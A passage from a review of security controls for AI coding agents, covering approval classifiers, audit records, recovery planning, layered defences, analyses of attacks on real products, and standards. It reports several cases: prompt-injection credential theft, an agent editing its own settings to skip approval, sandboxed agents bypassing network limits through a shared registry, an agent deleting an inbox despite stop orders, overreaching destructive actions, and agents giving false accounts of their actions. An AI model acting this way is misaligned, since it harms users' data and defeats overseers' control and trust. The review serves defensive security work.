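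Anthropic tested the classifier on 52 real cases in which Claude had gone further than its user wanted, and the classifier missed 17% of them. It also wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary tool calls. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the danger but wrongly treated something the user had said as consent. For instance, "Clean up the PR" doesn't authorise overwriting a project's history.

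YoloFS, a file system built by Zhong and colleagues, reduces the need to decide in advance. It holds an agent's changes in a staging area until the user accepts them, and prompts the user during the task only for sensitive access, such as reading files outside the project. On 112 simple file tasks, Claude Code averaged 0.4 prompts per task with YoloFS and 0.9 without it, and completed nearly all the tasks either way. Codex with its ordinary sandbox also averaged 0.4.

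Another test used 11 routine-looking commands that secretly damaged files. YoloFS showed Claude the effects, and Claude noticed and undid the damage in eight cases. It accepted the changes in the other three, but the user could still have rejected them. The test projects had at most 41 lines of code, so the damage was easy to spot. In a large project, the final review could contain too many changes for anyone to read properly.

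In *How Agents Ask for Permission*, Michael and Roesner (2026) tried five commercial agents from Anthropic and OpenAI in May and June 2026. The agents tended either to interrupt users often or to hand decisions to an automatic reviewer that users could barely inspect or control.

### What human approval still catches

Other evidence supports human approval more strongly than the 13.6% figure does. Per-action approval blocked the most overreach in Yan's experiment. Anthropic's 52 test cases came partly from actions that Claude proposed and employees refused, including in real work. In the tester study, people stopped six dangerous commands that the classifier allowed, although the classifier stopped 800 that people approved.

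People also seem to engage more with larger decisions. Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans it presents, compared with 3% of individual permission requests. They may often reject a plan because they want different code rather than because they have noticed a risk, but they are at least reading it.

Human approval is most useful when the user has information the software lacks. In one of Anthropic's internal incidents, a user asked an agent to cancel "my job", and the agent picked the job with the most similar name and tried to delete it. A classifier can detect that the agent is guessing, but the user knows which job they meant. A short question naming the job and its owner would be much better than a prompt showing the raw command.

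Anthropic still recommends that people themselves review high-stakes changes to production systems. It also acknowledged in its earlier post that the classifier could be a step backwards for someone who carefully checks every action.

### What a useful record links

People who approve agents' actions will miss some attacks, so investigators need to be able to reconstruct them. A plain list of tool calls, like the log of the credential theft, isn't enough, because coding agents routinely read files and make web requests, so the theft looks like normal work.

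Chen and colleagues recommend structured records that tie each action and memory entry to the user's request, the step in the plan and the permission that allowed it. For the theft, a useful record might look like this:

| | Reading the cloud keys | Making the web request |
|---|---|---|
| User's request | Summarise issues and update the documentation | The same |
| Plan step | Absent from the original plan | Absent from the original plan |
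| Permission | Inherited from the developer's account | General permission to contact websites |
| Input source | An issue written by a stranger | The same issue and the key file |
| Effect | The keys entered the model's context | The keys reached an unfamiliar server |

Anyone reading this record can see that a stranger's text came before an unplanned read of a secret, which then left the computer. The record doesn't prove that the text caused the theft, but it shows what the model had read by then, which is usually enough to know where to look.

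The software around the agent has to record what the agent does, because the agent's own account is unreliable. Zhong and colleagues found that the agent carried on as if nothing had happened in 68% of the misuse reports that described its reaction, and gave a false account in 11%. Recording only the command text isn't enough, since the same command can have different effects on different days.

A classifier and an investigator also need different information. Hiding tool outputs from Anthropic's classifier protects it from planted instructions, but also prevents it from telling whether the agent got a job number from a query or made it up. An investigator needs those outputs, so operators should keep them in a separate store that the agent can't change. They should also restrict who can read the store, because it will contain secrets.

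### Attribute, contain, revoke, repair

Chen and colleagues argue that operators should plan recovery before they deploy an agent, and that it should support four tasks.

| Task | In the credential theft | What must exist beforehand |
|---|---|---|
| Attribute | Trace the web request to the planted issue | Linked records, kept long enough and out of the agent's reach |
| Contain | Stop the agent and block its connections | A stop control outside the model, and someone with authority to use it |
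| Revoke | Cancel the stolen keys and any other access the agent had | A list of credentials and installed components, with a way to cancel each one |
| Repair | Restore damaged files and replace the keys | Backups or staged changes, and a tested procedure |

Operators shouldn't always follow this order. If an agent is still sending out data, they should stop the agent before working out why, saving its records first if that takes only a moment.

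Telling an agent to stop does not reliably contain it. Yan describes a safety researcher who instructed an open-source agent to confirm before acting. The agent started deleting messages from her real inbox anyway and continued after she told it to stop. A dependable stop control ends the program or cuts off its access, regardless of how the model responds to the instruction. It must also cover subagents and scheduled jobs, which could otherwise keep running.

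Revocation is harder when an agent uses a person's own credentials. Cancelling a developer's cloud keys could break every other program that depends on them, so the company may hesitate. Cancelling a temporary key issued only for the agent's task would disrupt nothing else. Removing a malicious tool from a registry leaves installed copies working, so the operator also needs to know every computer that has it. Chen and colleagues also want revocation to invalidate whatever the revoked component produced, such as files or memory entries that other agents now rely on.

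Some damage cannot be repaired. Zhong and colleagues found that, among the reports with a known outcome, 31% of cases were easy to reverse, 29% took substantial effort to reverse and 40% involved permanent loss. People are probably more likely to post about permanent losses, so their true share may be lower.

Many developers rely on the version control system Git to undo mistakes, but Git doesn't track every file and normally stores its history inside the project. An agent with write access can delete that history, as it does in one version of Chen and colleagues' theft scenario. Backups also can't make a leaked key secret again, so the company has to replace the key and check what the thief did with it.

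### Evidence from deployment

There is little research on whether people and logs catch what goes wrong. Of the 50 papers that Chen and colleagues reviewed, three concern the boundary between organisations and operators, and only one reports direct deployment experience, a retrospective on defending Google's Gemini. One likely reason is that researchers can build a benchmark on their own but need a company's cooperation to study its approvals, logs and incidents, and companies have little incentive to publish their failures.

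More evidence has appeared since that review's search ended in March 2026, much of it from Anthropic. Anthropic compared manually approved and automatic-mode Claude Code sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety system had flagged. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested occurred in 6.3% of the manually approved sessions and 2.4% of the automatic-mode sessions. The sample includes only flagged sessions from users who allow Anthropic to analyse their data, so these aren't rates for ordinary use. Users also chose their own mode, so the two groups may have differed in habits and tasks.

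Anthropic also describes actions the classifier blocked inside the company. In one case, Claude had queued deletions that would have destroyed training jobs running on hundreds of GPUs. In another, a user asked for read-only access to billing, and Claude tried to use a role with full administrative control. At the payroll company Gusto, about 10% of sessions included at least one block, though that figure doesn't distinguish dangerous actions from false alarms.

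Users change how they supervise agents as they gain experience. Resilient Cyber's *the human in the loop illusion* reports from another Anthropic study that users approved everything automatically in about 20% of sessions when they were new and in more than 40% by their 750th session. According to Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic's Claude Code*, experienced users also interrupted the agent more often. Salerno and colleagues found a similar mix, with 69.2% of respondents saying they interrupt or redirect agents during a task and 52.3% saying they check the result afterwards.

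This kind of supervision may suit long tasks better than approving every command, but it can come too late to prevent a leaked key or a deleted database. Anthropic's two posts on automatic mode mostly describe blocked actions. They don't report how long it took to notice a successful attack, cancel the agent's access or repair the damage, which a company would need to know to plan its own response.

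## Combining the controls into one design

Each control covered so far leaves a gap that another has to fill. CaMeL sets the plan before the agent reads untrusted data, but it trusts the tool descriptions. A signature identifies who published a tool server, but doesn't stop malicious instructions in a GitHub issue. Human reviewers miss most of the dangerous commands they are asked to approve. Two groups of researchers have proposed principles for combining the controls.

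### Two sets of principles

Chen and colleagues derived six engineering principles from the papers they reviewed. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* has five, based on decades of work on operating systems, networks and other conventional systems.

| Chen and colleagues | *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* |
|---|---|
| Treat the model's plans as proposals, and check them with ordinary software before acting | Complete mediation: a reference monitor checks every request |
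| Grant explicit capabilities instead of ambient authority | Least privilege |
| Protect memory as lasting state | Partly covered by tamper resistance |
| Treat tools and skills as a software supply chain | No counterpart |
| Plan for recovery before deployment | No counterpart |
| Evaluate the whole platform as well as attack success | No counterpart |
| Part of the design, but not a separate principle | Secure information flow |
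| No counterpart | Tamper resistance: nobody can subvert the trusted computing base |
| No counterpart | Allowance for human error |

The first two rows are nearly the same advice. Most of the other differences arise because Chen and colleagues consider a platform's whole lifecycle, including how tools get onto it and what happens after a compromise, while the other set mostly covers what must hold while the agent runs.

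Tamper resistance is the most important addition to Chen and colleagues' list. In one attack, planted text led Sourcegraph's coding agent Amp to edit its own settings file, which let it run commands without asking for approval. A policy engine that read its rules from that file would have enforced the attacker's rules.

Few of these controls are new. Saltzer and Schroeder's 1975 paper included least privilege and complete mediation, and Denning published a model of secure information flow in 1976. The supply-chain principle is adapted from signing tools such as Sigstore. The separation of plans from untrusted data has a precedent in databases, where a prepared statement fixes the structure of a query before a user's text goes into it.

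Allowance for human error is close to psychological acceptability, the 1975 principle that security shouldn't make a system much harder to use. Zhang and colleagues illustrate the older principle with Robert Morris's joke that the three rules of computer security are not to own a computer, not to turn it on and not to use it. Allowance for human error is broader because it also covers administrators who write overly permissive policies and developers who introduce bugs into the reference monitor.

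### The credential theft, layer by layer

Chen and colleagues arrange their principles into five layers. They combined parts that other researchers had tested separately, but did not build the whole design. The table follows the credential theft through the layers, on the assumption at each one that the earlier layers have failed.

| Layer | What it does | Effect on the theft |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Intent and plan separation | Keeps the issue text apart from instructions, and asks for fresh approval if the plan expands | Stopped |
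| 2. Policy and capability mediation | Checks each tool call against permissions limited in scope and time | Stopped |
| 3. Contained execution | Runs tools in a sandbox that denies access to files and the network by default | Stopped or limited |
| 4. Provenance, memory integrity and audit | Links each action and memory entry to its source | Recorded |
| 5. Supply chain and organisational governance | Reviews tools before use and defines who responds to incidents | Limited, once someone notices |

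Layer 1 works only if the host program can tell a harmful change of plan from an ordinary one. The documentation task requires some replanning, so the host program should let the agent open another documentation page but ask the developer for approval before the agent opens the developer's cloud keys. The developer then has to refuse, which is the least dependable step.

A layer 2 rule against opening credential files stops the theft regardless of what the model outputs or the developer believes. The rule must cover the shell as well as the file-reading tool, and it won't protect a copy of the keys left in the project folder.

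If a shell command gets past that rule, the sandbox at layer 3 can keep the keys out of reach, provided nobody has given the sandbox access to the developer's home folder. If the agent can read the keys, a network block can stop it from sending them. But this task needs a connection to GitHub, so the token must be read-only, or the agent could publish the keys there. The design also supplies secrets through a separate component and revokes them when the tool finishes, so a stolen temporary key would soon stop working and the theft would do limited damage.

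The keys have already leaked by the time layer 4 applies. Linked records could cut the time it takes to discover the leak from days to minutes, but only if an alert is set up or a person is monitoring the log, and the agent can't alter it. In the version of the scenario where the agent also deletes the project's history, the developer needs a backup too.

Layer 5's checks on tools would make no difference here, because the GitHub tool server was not malicious. The layer's other parts matter more, because a company-wide policy can supply the rule that layer 2 enforces, and an incident plan can name the person who cancels the keys. Although the layer is listed last, much of its work has to happen before the agent starts.

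### Layers that fail together

Several barriers offer much less protection if one mistake disables more than one of them. In an invented example, each of the first three layers misses 10% of thefts. If the misses are independent, one theft in a thousand gets past all three. Now suppose that in 5% of installations the developer has granted access to the whole home folder and the open internet, which disables layers 2 and 3 at once. The share of thefts that succeed becomes

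$$0.95 \times 0.001 + 0.05 \times 0.1 \approx 0.6\%.$$

That is about six times as many, and nearly all the extra thefts come from the badly configured installations. Checking configurations would therefore help more than adding a fourth barrier that depends on the same settings.

A shared service can cause the same problem. In the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI's agents ran in separate sandboxes that all used one package registry. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* explains that the registry could make outside requests for the agents and that the agents could write to it. The agents used it to bypass the network restrictions and to communicate between runs that were supposed to be isolated.

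The layers can also allow every step of a sequence that is harmful as a whole. Lotfi and colleagues describe a clinical agent whose hospital discharges are each justified but together violate a required observation period. They say no deployed mechanism connects the actions available to an agent with the sequences of actions the governing rules permit. Chen and colleagues' layer 4 would at least preserve evidence of the sequence.

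### Eleven attacks on real products

*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* supports its principles by analyzing eleven past attacks on products including Microsoft 365 Copilot, ChatGPT, Cursor and Devin. For each attack, a summary table marks the principles that the product violated, but the written description sometimes lists different ones.

| Principle | Attacks marked in the summary table | Attacks in the written descriptions |
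|---|---|---|
| Secure information flow | 11 | 11 |
| Least privilege | 6 | 7 |
| Complete mediation | 3 | 4 |
| Tamper resistance | 2 | 3 |
| Allowance for human error | 2 | 1 |

The table and the text differ in three cases. For SpAIware, the attack on ChatGPT's memory, the text adds least privilege because the app could contact any server at any time. For Cursor, it adds complete mediation and tamper resistance. For ChatGPT Operator, a browsing agent, the table marks human error but the text lists only information flow. The same principle ranks first either way, but the smaller counts are too uncertain to rank the others with confidence.

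The finding that all eleven attacks violated the information flow principle is also less impressive than it looks. The paper defines the principle as preventing leaks of sensitive information, but it also counts cases in which an agent accepted instructions from an unknown source. By that broader definition, every successful indirect prompt injection counts as a violation. All eleven attacks used planted or manipulated content, so the result was close to guaranteed.

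Ten of the eleven cases come from Embrace The Red, a security blog that is also one of the affiliations listed on the paper. None of the eleven began with a malicious tool or skill installed from a registry, so the sample contains no evidence about Chen and colleagues' supply-chain layer. The counts also don't measure how often real attackers exploit each weakness.

The paper argues that the principles could have prevented these attacks, but it doesn't test this by adding the controls to the products and repeating the attacks. Some of the arguments are strong. For example, the attack on Amp could not have worked as described if Amp had been unable to edit its own settings. Other arguments are weaker. In the "AI ClickFix" attack, a web page tricked an agent into pasting a command into a terminal. The paper suggests requiring the user's consent before anything from a browser's clipboard goes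 into a terminal, but acknowledges that this would make the agent less useful and leave the user with a difficult decision.

According to the analysis, the defences suggested for Copilot give incomplete guarantees. It is therefore useful for finding missing controls, but a poor basis for estimating how many attacks the principles would stop. A proper test would replay each attack with and without the control, let the attacker adapt, and measure how many ordinary tasks the agent still completes.

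### What combining them costs

No deployed system had all five layers in March 2026, so nobody could have measured how much engineering work the full design requires or how much it reduces performance and utility. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* accepts that system-level controls have these drawbacks but gives no figures. The best available numbers come from earlier tests of single controls.

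| Control | Layer | Measured cost or saving |
|---|---|---|
| CaMeL | 1 | Task success fell by 21.6 percentage points on professional tasks (average of five models). Token use was about 2.8 times as high with GPT-4o |
| Fides | 1 and 2 | GPT-4o completed 50.0% of ordinary tasks instead of 84.3% |
| Progent | 2 | Little change in the number of ordinary tasks completed |
| Claude Code's sandbox | 3 | 84% fewer approval prompts |
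| Enforced source labels on memory | 4 | A question to the user for about 14% of requests |
| Approval of changed tool listings | 5 | About one approval a month for someone with ten typical servers |

These figures come from different models and tasks, so adding them up would be meaningless. It is possible to say how losses from controls on the same tasks would combine. If control $i$ on its own makes the agent fail a share $c_i$ of the tasks it used to complete, and the controls don't interact, the combined loss $C$ satisfies

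$$\max_i c_i \le C \le \sum_i c_i.$$

If three controls block 20%, 10% and 5% of tasks on their own, together they would block between 20%, if the blocked tasks overlap fully, and 35%, if they don't overlap at all. Interactions between the controls could push the result outside this range. A model might complete a task with hidden variables or with a narrow policy but fail with both. On the other hand, the sandbox reduces the number of approval prompts, so one control can make another less burdensome.

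AgentSandbox, a design from Zhang and colleagues, comes closest to a combined test. It creates a temporary agent for each task. A firewall checks that agent's traffic against fixed rules, and a filter checks its answer before it reaches the persistent agent that keeps the user's profile.

Zhang and colleagues report that AgentSandbox remains highly useful whether or not it is under attack, while greatly reducing privacy risks. This is encouraging, but AgentSandbox covers only part of the five-layer design. It has no equivalent of signed tools or an incident plan, and its data-sharing policy adapts by trial and feedback, whereas Chen and colleagues want a deterministic policy engine at layer 2.

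CaMeL's extra tokens would raise the cost of a 50-cent task to about $1.40. That increase is trivial for a task that can expose a company's cloud account, but significant for a service that runs millions of harmless tasks. Delay has been measured less often. One of the few figures, which Chu reports second-hand, is about 15% lower throughput for one memory defence.

It also makes sense to introduce the least burdensome controls first. A fixed rule against opening cloud keys and a sandbox without the home folder block few legitimate documentation tasks, and either one would have stopped the credential theft. Full tracking of information flow is much more burdensome, so it is best suited to agents that must combine secrets with untrusted content.

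### Adoption in products

Parts of every layer exist in products, but the coverage is uneven.

| Layer | What exists | What is incomplete |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Claude Code can present a plan for approval | Codex adds tool results to the same prompt from which the model plans |
| 2 | Claude Code has permission rules | The classifier in its automatic mode doesn't review every action |
| 3 | Codex and Claude Code have sandboxes | Codex's covers only its own shell tool, and Claude Code's is optional |
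| 4 | Claude Code takes snapshots of files before editing them | Memory with enforced source labels is mostly a research technique |
| 5 | ClawHub scans skills automatically | Signing and build records are largely absent from the MCP ecosystem |

Microsoft has released an Agent Control Specification as part of its Agent Governance Toolkit. A developer writes a manifest that defines where, when and how the software evaluates and enforces policies, whichever agent framework or policy language the developer uses. According to Microsoft's documentation, the specification's software makes each policy decision and a separate host layer enforces it. The specification fits the second layer well and could also help with the lack of a shared policy language among existing defences.

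### OWASP's Agent Control Standard

The OWASP GenAI Security Project's *Agent Control Standard (ACS)* is a different project with the same initials. It defines how agent platforms expose hooks, which are points where outside software can inspect an action, and how policies work through them. OWASP announced in September 2026 that it had received the standard as a donation, and said the standard extends the GenAI Security Project's guidance towards enforcement at run time.

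CIO Influence reports that a hook runs when an agent receives input, calls a tool, moves from planning to execution, stores a memory, executes code or starts a subagent. The policy software then allows, denies or modifies the action. The memory hook is useful because none of the twelve defences that Chen and colleagues compared protected memory.

The standard gives a company a place to put its checks, but the company still has to decide what to allow. It provides complete mediation only if the platform has a hook on every route to a protected resource. An undated copy of the ACS roadmap schedules support for denying or modifying actions in MCP and A2A for version 3. If that is still the plan, checks on tool servers and on messages between agents will for now depend more on each platform's own software.

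In November, the OWASP GenAI Security Project also published a guide for developers, *Securing Agentic Applications V2*. Like the standard, the guide is voluntary. It covers architecture, identity, runtime protection, supply chains and testing, which together span most of the five layers.

### Official guidance

Governments have accepted many of the same principles. In May 2026, cybersecurity agencies from the United States, Britain, Australia, Canada and New Zealand published joint guidance on adopting agents. *Operationalizing the OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications* (Trent, 2026) reports that the guidance recommends starting with low-risk tasks, enforcing least privilege and human oversight, isolating agents to limit damage, and, until evaluation methods improve, assuming that agents may behave unexpectedly.

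NIST has several relevant projects, most of them unfinished. In August 2025, it proposed "control overlays" that would adapt its general catalogue of security controls to AI, including single-agent and multi-agent systems (NIST, 2025). Its project page later still listed both agent overlays as proposed use cases, and the outline available for download covered predictive AI. In February 2026, NIST started a programme on standards for agent interoperability, identity and security (SiliconANGLE, *NIST launches AI Agent Standards Initiative as autonomous AI moves into production*, 2026). A series of posts on agent identity followed, including *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth, 2026).

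*Adversarial Machine Learning* (Hamin, 2026), the newest draft, classifies attacks and mitigations. NIST (2026) says the draft focuses on attacks on agentic systems, and is accepting comments on it until 18 December. The draft should give other standards a common vocabulary, but it doesn't set requirements for products.

*Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (NIST, NSA and CISA, 2026) gives the most specific guidance on recovery. Its ten voluntary practices cover preparing for, detecting, responding to, recovering from and reporting incidents. They include securing the monitors themselves and strengthening containment before an agent resumes work. The practices resemble Chen and colleagues' advice on recovery, but also include considering who else needs to know about an incident.

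The document is mainly for organisations that train or evaluate highly capable agents, though it says the practices may also apply to those that deploy them. Its definition of a "control incident" covers only actions that neither the operator nor an attacker directed. The credential theft would fall outside this definition because a stranger directed the agent through an issue. A company could still use most of the practices to respond to the theft.

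### Does any system have all five layers?

Chen and colleagues wrote in March 2026 that no deployed system implemented all five layers, and that standards for capability manifests, signed tool descriptions and provenance records did not yet exist. There is no good evidence that any system had all five by early December. The documented products have the gaps listed above, and a platform that installs tools from the official MCP registry can't rely on it for the signatures that layer 5 requires.

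A company could get around this by approving, signing and hosting every tool itself, and might already have a complete system that it hasn't described publicly. To show that the system was complete, it would need to report, as well as listing its features, whether each layer covers every tool, memory store and subagent, and how turning on all five layers affects the agent's ordinary work.
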